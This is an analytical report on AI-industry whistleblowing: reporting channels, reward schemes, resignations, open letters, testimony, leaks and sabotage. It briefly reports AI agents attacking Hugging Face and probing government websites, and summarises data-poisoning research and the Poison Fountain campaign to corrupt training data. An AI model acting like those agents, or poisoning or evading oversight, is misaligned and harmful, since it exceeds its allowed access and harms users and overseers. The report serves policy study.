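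The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that people can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. Officials can ask follow-up questions, such as how many trials the tester ran, through a secure inbox without learning the reporter's name.

By August 2026 the AI Office had two other reporting routes, one for general complaints and one for companies that build products on someone else's model. Both require complainants to identify themselves. On the route for companies, the accused provider can see the file when it defends itself, according to PPC Land. An employee who fills in the wrong form could therefore lose her anonymity. She could also report to the wrong authority, because national bodies supervise many AI systems and the AI Office only some, as CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* notes.

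No official figures on the tool's use appear to be public, but the AI Office's staffing gives some idea of how many reports it could handle. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit's staff may be enough to examine a few dozen serious reports a year, but they have other work and could not keep up with thousands.

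### The British list has no entry for AI safety

The UK left the EU before the Directive's deadline and relies on its own Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. The Act protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a danger to anybody's health or safety, even if it breaks no law. If the tester worked in London, she could therefore report a lawful but dangerous launch to her employer and be protected. The Act also covers many agency workers, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves.

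For reports outside the company, the Act relies on a list of "prescribed persons", most of them regulators. The tester must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the recipient's remit and that her information is substantially true. This standard is higher than the one for telling her employer, and a few trials with odd results might not meet it.

The list includes the Information Commissioner for personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority for financial firms, and the Health and Safety Executive for dangers arising from work. In 2025 no body on it had general responsibility for AI safety, and it did not include the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The tester could go to the Information Commissioner if the logging failure exposed customers' data, but she would have no obvious regulator to tell if the model had escaped its developer's control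 without involving personal data. Members of Parliament are on the list, but only for matters that another listed body covers.

The Act also protects some wider disclosures, even to a journalist. The disclosure must be reasonable, the worker must not make it for personal gain, and she must meet a further condition, such as having already told her employer. If the failure is exceptionally serious, she can be justified in going public without telling her employer first. These tests leave a lot to the judgement of a tribunal months later. Adding the AI Security Institute to the list would give British insiders a clear recipient with the right expertise, although the Institute would still need a legal power to demand records from companies.

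### What 30 earlier cases suggest

Experts supported whistleblower protection for AI before most of these rules applied to it. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce four kinds of risk, such as disruption of critical sectors. Depending on the risk, 66% to 75% agreed that whistleblower protections would be effective, and 99% thought them technically feasible. For reporting incidents and sharing security information, agreement on effectiveness was higher, at 70% to 91%. But only about 8% of the experts worked in industry, and the survey assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. The results therefore reflect what experts in 2024 hoped a well-run system could achieve, and offer little guidance on how to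 build one.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks for lessons in other industries. Beri and Baker randomly chose 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using news reports, interviews and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and what followed.

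Where the sources didn't settle a question, Beri and Baker gave a range. The lower figure includes only the clear cases, and the upper figure adds the unclear ones.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge as a motive | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Fear of retaliation as a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act, as a deterrent | 40–83% |
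| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

At least a third of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have held a grudge, though each could have several motives, so a regulator who dismissed every report from a resentful employee would have missed many of these cases. Half first reported internally, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside their organization. This fits the pattern in the cases AIWI has studied.

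The 30 cases cannot show what makes a warning succeed, because all of them succeeded at least enough to become known. The sample leaves out people who stayed silent or were ignored, as well as most of those who reported anonymously and were never identified, which probably explains much of the 13% figure. The retaliation figure may be too high, because a dismissal is more newsworthy than a quiet correction. Even a representative sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way for a figure near 60%. About 43% of the organisations were government bodies, and none of the cases comes from today's frontier AI industry.

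Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. The office should pay rewards out of fines, and fines should be large enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the law. Governments should ban retaliation and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence. The office should accept anonymous tips, have strong cybersecurity, and have enough staff and money to investigate the tips it receives. It should also publicise the programme, earn insiders' trust and offer them advice.

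The advice service may be the most useful of these for the tester. Much of her difficulty is that she doesn't know whether a few missing logs amount to a breach, and someone who had seen similar reports could tell her before she risked her job. The high figures for retaliation and doubt support the case for protection and adequate staffing. But the case for rewards rests mainly on other research, because only four of the 30 used legal procedures that could have paid them.

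### Why a regulator should take anonymous tips

For the tester, staying unknown to her employer is worth more than a good legal claim, which might take years to win and would not restore her standing with colleagues in a small industry. Two of the four people in the sample who sought anonymity later lost it, but both had leaked government secrets for publication, so their cases are weak evidence about reporting to a regulator.

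Anonymity makes the office's work harder. The office can't easily check that a reporter works where she claims to, and one person could pose as ten people. A competitor could also send false tips to subject a rival to inquiries that waste its time. The EU requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, but those penalties do little to deter someone nobody can identify.

Beri and Baker suggest that insiders could also send tips through a lawyer, who would confirm that the client works for the company, pass on the office's questions and keep the client's name confidential. Insiders who can't afford a lawyer would still need an online inbox. An office could offer both and give more initial weight to tips that a lawyer has checked. If the company later identifies an anonymous reporter and punishes her, the Directive gives her the same protection as someone who signed her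 name, provided she met the other conditions.

### How the SEC calculates a reward

The Directive offers no rewards. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties above $1 million, and it chooses the percentage. If it collected a $50 million penalty, the reward would be between $5 million and $15 million.

Suppose reporting would cost the tester $1.5 million in lost pay and shares, and she thinks her tip has a 20% chance of leading to a $50 million penalty. If the award is 10% of the penalty, her expected award is 0.2 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $1 million, which is less than she would lose. At 30%, it is $3 million. She would break even at 15%, but she won't know the percentage when she decides whether to report.

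A 20% chance of an award would be far better than average. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in the 2024 fiscal year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. That is about one award for every 530 tips, although many awards go to people who reported in earlier years. At those odds, even a 30% award on a $50 million penalty would have an expected value of only about $28,000.

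The size of a reward also depends on the size of the fine. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If the state used the SEC's formula and paid out 10% to 30% of that, the tester would get at most $300,000, well under a year's pay for a typical engineer at a leading developer. Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most infringements. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $150 million, and the same formula would then give her $15 million to $45 million. She would get nothing under either law if the danger she reported wasn't a violation, because there would be no fine.

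Beri and Baker suggest that an AI scheme might need to pay more than 30%, because insiders give up unusually lucrative careers, unless the fines are large enough to make up for that loss. They also say the reward must stay below the fine. Otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, collect the reward and share the profit. They would consider excluding people such as auditors, who already have good reasons to find wrongdoing. A strict exclusion could rule out the tester, even though she is the sort of person an AI office would most want to hear from.

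The SEC's programme had led to more than $4 billion in penalties by 2023. This shows that paid tips can lead to large cases, but not how many of those tips the agency would have received without paying. Beri and Baker cite better evidence, a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Experiments on whether rewards weaken people's moral motives have given conflicting results.

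### What could go wrong with rewards

A chance of winning millions will attract people with nothing useful to report. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If regulators fined innocent companies as readily as guilty ones, companies would gain little by obeying the law. The practical problem is sorting the tips. Critics of the SEC say that only 30 to 50 employees sift tens of thousands of tips a year. At 25,000 tips a year, each employee would handle two or three every working day. An AI office would probably receive fewer tips, but checking whether a model evaded its monitoring could take a specialist weeks.

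Rewards could also lead employees to skip internal channels. This needn't happen often, since most of the insiders behind the SEC's successful cases in 2021 had reported internally first. The SEC's rules help, because an employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days is treated as if she had gone to the SEC on the earlier date. An AI scheme could copy this rule, so that the tester could give her manager a chance to explain the logs without worrying that a colleague would claim the reward first.

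The timing of the reward is a more serious problem for AI. A whistleblower who receives a percentage of the fine is paid only after a company has broken the law, and often gets more if the damage is large. If the tester warns the regulator before the launch and the company extends its tests, there may be no fine and she gets nothing. If she waits until the model has harmed people, she could become rich. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but it has no fine to share when a warning prevents the violation. An AI office could instead pay a fixed sum, say $500,000, for a warning that leads a company to correct a serious fault before release. It should refuse to pay anyone who helped cause the fault, to discourage engineers from planting faults and then reporting them.

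The hardest objection to answer concerns trade secrets. A large reward gives employees a reason to copy as much as they can, and the office would end up holding secrets from many competing developers, making it a target for spies and criminals. The Directive limits this risk by protecting only disclosures that the reporter reasonably thinks necessary and by restricting how authorities use trade secrets. An office could reduce the risk further by asking for a description first and refusing to accept code or model weights through its inbox.

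## Going public through resignations, open letters and leaks

Suppose the tester has told her manager and a regulator about the logging failure, and neither will act before the launch. She can still go public by resigning and publishing her reasons, signing an open letter with colleagues, testifying to lawmakers or giving her test results to a journalist.

If an employee resigns and writes that her company is reckless, readers learn that someone who knows the model is alarmed, but nothing about the model itself. Anyone who trusts the company more than her can ignore the post. Leaked test logs would be stronger evidence, because they show what the model did, whatever readers think of her. They would also help her employer identify her as the source, since few people could have copied them.

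### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports. He was warning about future systems that can improve themselves, and he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

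Coxon had little to report about misconduct at Anthropic. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios in the interview that Mills (2026) published in *Scoop*. But he said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. His criticism of Anthropic therefore mostly predicted what competition would make it do.

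Coxon had better evidence for what his colleagues believed. He said that people at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time", and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger said that his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade was above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making far more capable systems act as people intend. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing advanced models, also backed Coxon. Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity.

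Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation. Shortly before, the company had said it was working to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

Coxon's remark about executives comes closer than anything else he wrote to whistleblowing as Near and Miceli define it, because a company that hides its own view of a danger may be acting illegitimately. But he named nobody, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned repeatedly about uncontrolled AI.

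### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

A month later David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that in three and a half years at OpenAI he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He had probably seen more of how OpenAI prepares a launch than Coxon, who worked at the start of the process.

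Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. The practice relies on the company being able to recover from its mistakes, which Robinson thought was no longer safe to assume. He wanted AI companies to plan as slowly and with as many backups as nuclear plants and busy airports do. He also called for new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

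Robinson cited the Hugging Face attack and called such incidents "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to Financial Express. The public already knew about the attack, but Robinson added an insider's opinion that it was not a fluke, which deserves some weight given his job. An outsider would need details to check that opinion, such as the name of a launch for which OpenAI cut a test short, and confidentiality agreements usually cover such details.

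OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. This only partly answers Robinson, since a company that pauses after each failure is still learning by trial and error. However, OpenAI had announced in September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, so it did not always put its launch schedule first.

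### "Pacing the Frontier"

An open letter lets hundreds of people make a statement that would be risky for one person to make alone, or easy to ignore. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published in late July, had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies by 29 July and soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

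The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, not for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when Gold (2026) wrote *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* for CNN.

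The 2026 letter was hardly an act of dissent, at least at the companies that endorsed it. It asked the government to act and disclosed nothing about any company's products, and an employee risks little by signing a letter that her chief executive has also signed. Two years earlier, the 13 people behind the "Right to Warn" letter were asking their employers to give something up, and six of them withheld their names.

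The letter is still useful evidence of what insiders expect, but the signatories agreed on very little beyond its text. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that humanity's survival depended on slowing down. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, credits its careful wording in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* with letting people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether it is time to slow down.

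John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, gave another reason to sign. He thought the letter would create "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A researcher may favour coordination but keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would call her an alarmist. One colleague's resignation can't show her that the others agree with her, but if a thousand of them sign a letter, she learns that they do, and they learn that everyone else knows it too.

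### Testimony to lawmakers

A witness at a hearing has to answer questions, and so does any representative the company sends. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard 106 speakers over about ten hours, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Coxon spoke, as did former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had worked at Google DeepMind. Senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath.

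Council speaker Julie Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, as Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody, even after the Council issued a subpoena.

The former insiders gave the Council more warnings than new facts. Coxon said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Asked about competition with China, Turner said the industry might be building its own adversary: "misaligned" AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend.

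Menin asked the companies' representatives to quantify the worst-case risk, and none gave a figure. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that a 1%, 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe would be equally unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer also said that developers should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that it will stay under human control. An employee who later saw OpenAI begin a training run without such a case could quote that statement in her report.

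Current employees can also bring evidence to a hearing. Menin invited them to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", as Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. Under New York's section 740, elected local bodies can receive protected reports, so a New York employee who described a specific danger to the Council would have some protection. The Council was also considering a bill to pay whistleblowers a share of the fines on AI companies that break the law.

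William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more specific claim to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024. He testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A senator could check this claim by asking OpenAI for its access records, which isn't possible with a prediction about the end of the decade.

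### The leaked Meta chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. It allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, to produce false information if they labelled it as untrue, and to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Global News carried the Reuters report under the headline *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

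The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but Meta could have blamed that on a malfunction. The document showed that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, along with its chief ethicist, had approved rules allowing such conversations. This made it evidence of a decision by the company, which Near and Miceli's definition requires. The document could not show how often the chatbots had such conversations.

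Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) could see why Meta kept its chatbot rules confidential, but he called such rules some of the best documentation of how these systems should behave. Outsiders who test a chatbot learn what it did on that occasion, and they can also learn from the rules what the company would accept.

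The same detail can expose whoever leaked the document. If 3,000 employees can open a policy document, but only 60 opened the version that leaked and five of those downloaded it, the company has five suspects. A rulebook for staff and contractors probably has many readers, so its source would be harder to identify than the tester. A journalist can help protect the source by quoting a document without publishing the file, which may carry hidden marks. Readers then have to trust the journalist, unless the company confirms that the document is authentic, as Meta did. If the company identified the source, they would have little legal protection, because most American whistleblower laws do not cover disclosures to the press.

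### What followed, and what caused it

Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. Four days later, and within three weeks of Coxon's post, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, as Lau and colleagues recount.

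Events already under way were enough to explain a pause in training without Coxon's resignation. Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier, and Altman had said in July that companies might have to slow down. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that month, and in September OpenAI disclosed that they had also probed government websites. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published, and his post is probably why the Council wanted to hear from him. It did not persuade President Trump, who dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" that month.

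The effect of "Pacing the Frontier" is hard to isolate because the executives who signed it could have supported coordination without a letter. Coordination carries a legal risk. After Amodei and Altman made their pledges, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. That risk gives some support to the signatories' view that companies need the government's help.

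The ten bills that members discussed at the Council hearing were already pending when it began, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*.

The Meta leak has the clearest effects. Meta said it removed the passages on children after Reuters asked questions, so the change came before publication. On 15 August Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, citing the reports. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) he demanded every draft of the standards and records of who had decided to change them, when and why. He could ask for "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" by name because the leak had revealed the title. In September Senator Ed Markey (2025) asked how Meta had produced and approved the document.

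| Public act | What outsiders learned | Main risk to the insider | Clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation | What many colleagues believed | Lost equity and future jobs | Public attention and an invitation to testify |
| Robinson's resignation | A safety manager's opinion of OpenAI's culture | Lost job and future jobs | A reply from OpenAI |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | That over a thousand staff wanted the option to slow down | Small, because executives signed too | Public endorsement by two employers |
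| Council hearing | The companies' answers under oath | Breaching confidentiality while answering questions | Statements that outsiders can later hold the companies to |
| Meta leak | Rules that Meta had approved | Dismissal or a lawsuit if identified | Removal of the passages on children and a Senate investigation |

One leak can't show that leaks generally work better. Meta's rules concerned children and were easy to understand, and Meta could easily delete a few paragraphs. Coxon was asking an entire industry to give up a race, and leaking a document instead would probably not have stopped it either.

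### The case against public warnings

Critics call predictions of catastrophe unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them, as Financial Express notes. They have a point, which some arithmetic makes clearer. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%, and you find them equally credible. If ten years pass safely, your confidence in the more optimistic researcher should rise only from 50% to about 52%:

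0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52

People with similar inside knowledge of AI can reach very different estimates of its risk. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Hubinger said only that it was above 10% within a decade, though their estimates may cover different periods. A decade without disaster would do little to show which estimate is better.

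The objection is much weaker against claims about the present. Hubinger could confirm what staff at Anthropic believed and that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. An auditor could check whether a company ran a test it had promised. Dwyer's answer to Menin also shows why a precise probability may not matter much, since even 1% would be far too high for a risk of this size. Insiders can reasonably say they are frightened, but the public should give more weight to what insiders have seen than to their probability estimates.

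The most dramatic version of a claim also gets the most publicity. Coxon's line about the end of the decade spread much further than his statement that current models pose no risk of extinction. According to the headline on Gold's article, employees were "calling for a slowdown", though in the letter they requested only the tools for one. Financial Express later attributed Hubinger's personal estimate to Anthropic. This selection for dramatic claims begins before any journalist is involved, because the most worried employees are also the most likely to resign and write about their concerns.

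A letter partly corrects for this by including people with milder views, but its organisers have to choose wording that every signatory can accept. Someone who resigns can't control the headlines, though she can make distortion harder by putting what she saw and what she fears in separate paragraphs.

People who leave may have their own interests, such as joining a competitor, raising money for a new organisation or acting on a grudge. Coxon gave up money by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he had no stake in Anthropic's value. But he still held equity in OpenAI, its main rival. It seems unlikely that he was trying to help OpenAI, since he wrote that many people there had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic understood them well.

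Companies have interests in these disputes too. An executive who warns that AI could end the world is also telling investors that his product is extremely powerful. Coxon anticipated this suspicion and insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". An agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from competitors.

Motives matter most when the public has to take someone's word. Meta's leaked rules would have been just as damaging if the source had wanted revenge, because Meta confirmed them. The credibility of an opinion about a company's culture depends much more on who holds it. If the tester resigns and can publish only her opinion, she should disclose in the same post what shares she owns and where she will work next.

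## Sabotage, refusal to work and unauthorised changes

The tester can probably change the model's files until she leaves. If her manager, a regulator and the press have all failed to delay the launch, she may be tempted to delay it herself. That would be sabotage, which means deliberately impairing a system, its data or its development without authority.

Other ways of obstructing a launch can look similar from outside. Suppose people at her company try the following:

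| Act | Does the person have authority? | Does the person want the system to work worse? | Does management know? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head of safety blocks the launch under a written company rule | Yes | No | Yes | Authorised veto |
| An engineer tells her manager she won't work on the launch | Only over her own work | No | Yes | Refusal to work |
| Forty engineers stop work until the company restores the four weeks of testing | Only over their own work | No | Yes | Strike |
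| An engineer rewrites the model's instructions overnight, skipping the usual review, to make it safer | No | No | Not at first | Unauthorised change |
| The tester corrupts the model's files | No | Yes | No | Sabotage |

The engineer who rewrites the instructions and the tester who corrupts the files both act without permission, and both may think they are protecting the public. Only the tester is a saboteur, because the tester wants the model to fail, while the engineer wants it to work better. The engineer has still broken a company rule, and her change can do harm. If the new instructions stop the model from answering questions about overdoses, a nurse may not get an answer she needs.

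### Refusing in the open at Google

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google said its work was non-offensive. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work, and about a dozen later resigned over it. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

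Most of these employees protested without refusing any of their own tasks. But that June, Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had declined to build a security feature Google needed for more sensitive military work, and that management had postponed it.

A later protest failed to end Google's part in Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, saying they had disrupted colleagues' work. The organisers said some of those dismissed had not taken part. Dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board.

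Maven was reportedly worth only about $9 million to Google at first, and thousands of employees objected to it, including engineers the company needed for future work. Google had far more to lose by cancelling Nimbus, and the sit-ins involved far fewer people. American labor law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but a protest about a customer may not qualify. Holding sit-ins also weakened the workers' legal position, because the US Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939) that a company could dismiss strikers who had occupied its factory buildings, even though the company had itself broken labor law.

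Even the success over Maven was limited. Other contractors, notably the data-analysis company Palantir, continued the programme, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

A refusal achieves more when the company can't easily replace the person. If a launch needs four specialists, two refusals stop it when only five people are qualified, but it would take 47 if 50 were qualified. In California, section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law. If the tester's rushed launch is legal, though, her company could probably dismiss her for refusing.

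### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. The company alleges that he tampered with code in June and July to disrupt a model-training project. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance says he did so because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources.

That October, rumours on Chinese social media put the damage at thousands of computer chips or millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", Firstpost reports. The company said the interference had affected a research project in its commercial technology team but not its official projects or other business.

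ByteDance then sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but rarely an intern and rarely for so much (Insurance Journal, 2024). A disrupted research project can waste months of work and a lot of computing power, which may explain why ByteDance sought such a large sum despite claiming that the damage was limited. English-language news reports do not record a judgment, so the company's account remains an allegation.

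While the suit was pending, a paper on image generation with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. ByteDance's commercial technology department had published the paper with Peking University, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024).

If ByteDance is right, this was sabotage over a workplace grievance. Nobody has reported that Tian thought the model dangerous or tried to warn anyone about it. The case offers little evidence on whether sabotage can protect the public, but it shows that a junior employee may be able to disrupt training for weeks.

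### Who changed Grok's instructions?

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of standing instructions it receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, included an instruction to disregard sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder reports that xAI reversed the change and blamed it on an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone first.

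By that account, it was an unauthorised change, not sabotage. The employee wanted to improve Grok, or at least to please the company, but made Grok's answers about the company's owner less honest.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody altered Grok's prompt again. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, sometimes in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, broke company policies and bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. Neowin notes that xAI did not say who was responsible or give a motive. Without that information, nobody outside xAI can tell whether the person was trying to damage Grok or spread a political view.

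xAI announced new controls in a statement that VentureBeat quotes:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts, so that the public could see and comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would have staff on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

The checks matter most, because they can stop a bad change before users see it. Publishing the prompt helps only if Grok uses the published text, which outsiders can't easily confirm. None of these controls prevents the company's own mistakes. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler after what xAI described as a faulty code update.

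Strict review can also slow down an urgent safety fix. A developer could authorise an engineer on duty to switch off a dangerous feature at once, with an automatic message to management and a review the next day. An employee who finds a serious fault at 3 a.m. could then call that engineer instead of altering the model herself.

### Poison Fountain

Some opponents want to damage AI systems in general. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, encourages people to corrupt AI training data. An anonymous source, quoted by Futurism, told the technology site The Register that the project's organisers work for major American AI companies. Nobody seems to have independently confirmed this.

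On the project's website, its backers cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They think regulation can't solve the problem because the technology is already available worldwide, and the source said that "what's left is weapons".

Whether taking part is sabotage depends on what a person does. Artists already use tools such as Glaze and Nightshade to make their own pictures useless for training, which is closer to protecting their property than to destroying someone else's. An AI company employee who secretly put faulty material into the company's training data would be a saboteur. An employee who only encouraged strangers to publish such material would be harder to classify, since she would not be misusing her access.

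The backers have some evidence that poisoning could work. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in each of four models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to corrupt a fixed percentage of the training data. But the fault was narrow and did not make the models worse in general. Leading commercial models are also probably much larger, and Fortune (2025) reports preliminary evidence that further training on clean data weakens the effect.

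In January 2026 it was too early to know how many people would join Poison Fountain or whether companies could filter out its material. No measurement of its effect on a commercial model appears to be public. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group devoted to poisoning that had gained 46,000 followers by August. There is no established link between that group and the insiders behind Poison Fountain. Poisoners once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to claim that President Trump had died of rabies. This is weak evidence of a damaged model, because the model may have repeated a false web page it had just retrieved.

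If the project did succeed, it would harm more than the AI companies. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* mentions the risk to users such as hospitals and banks. The largest developers can probably afford the best filters, so smaller companies and university researchers might suffer most. A corrupted model would also be less reliable, which makes little sense as a goal for anyone who already fears that people can't control AI.

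### Legal liability for damage

Whistleblower statutes protect employees for disclosing wrongdoing, but not for causing damage. If the tester reports the logging failure to the attorney general and then corrupts the files, her report may still be a protected disclosure, but the company can dismiss her for corrupting them. It can also sue her for the cost of repairs, as ByteDance is suing Tian. The EU's Whistleblower Directive likewise leaves people liable for acts that aren't necessary to reveal a breach.

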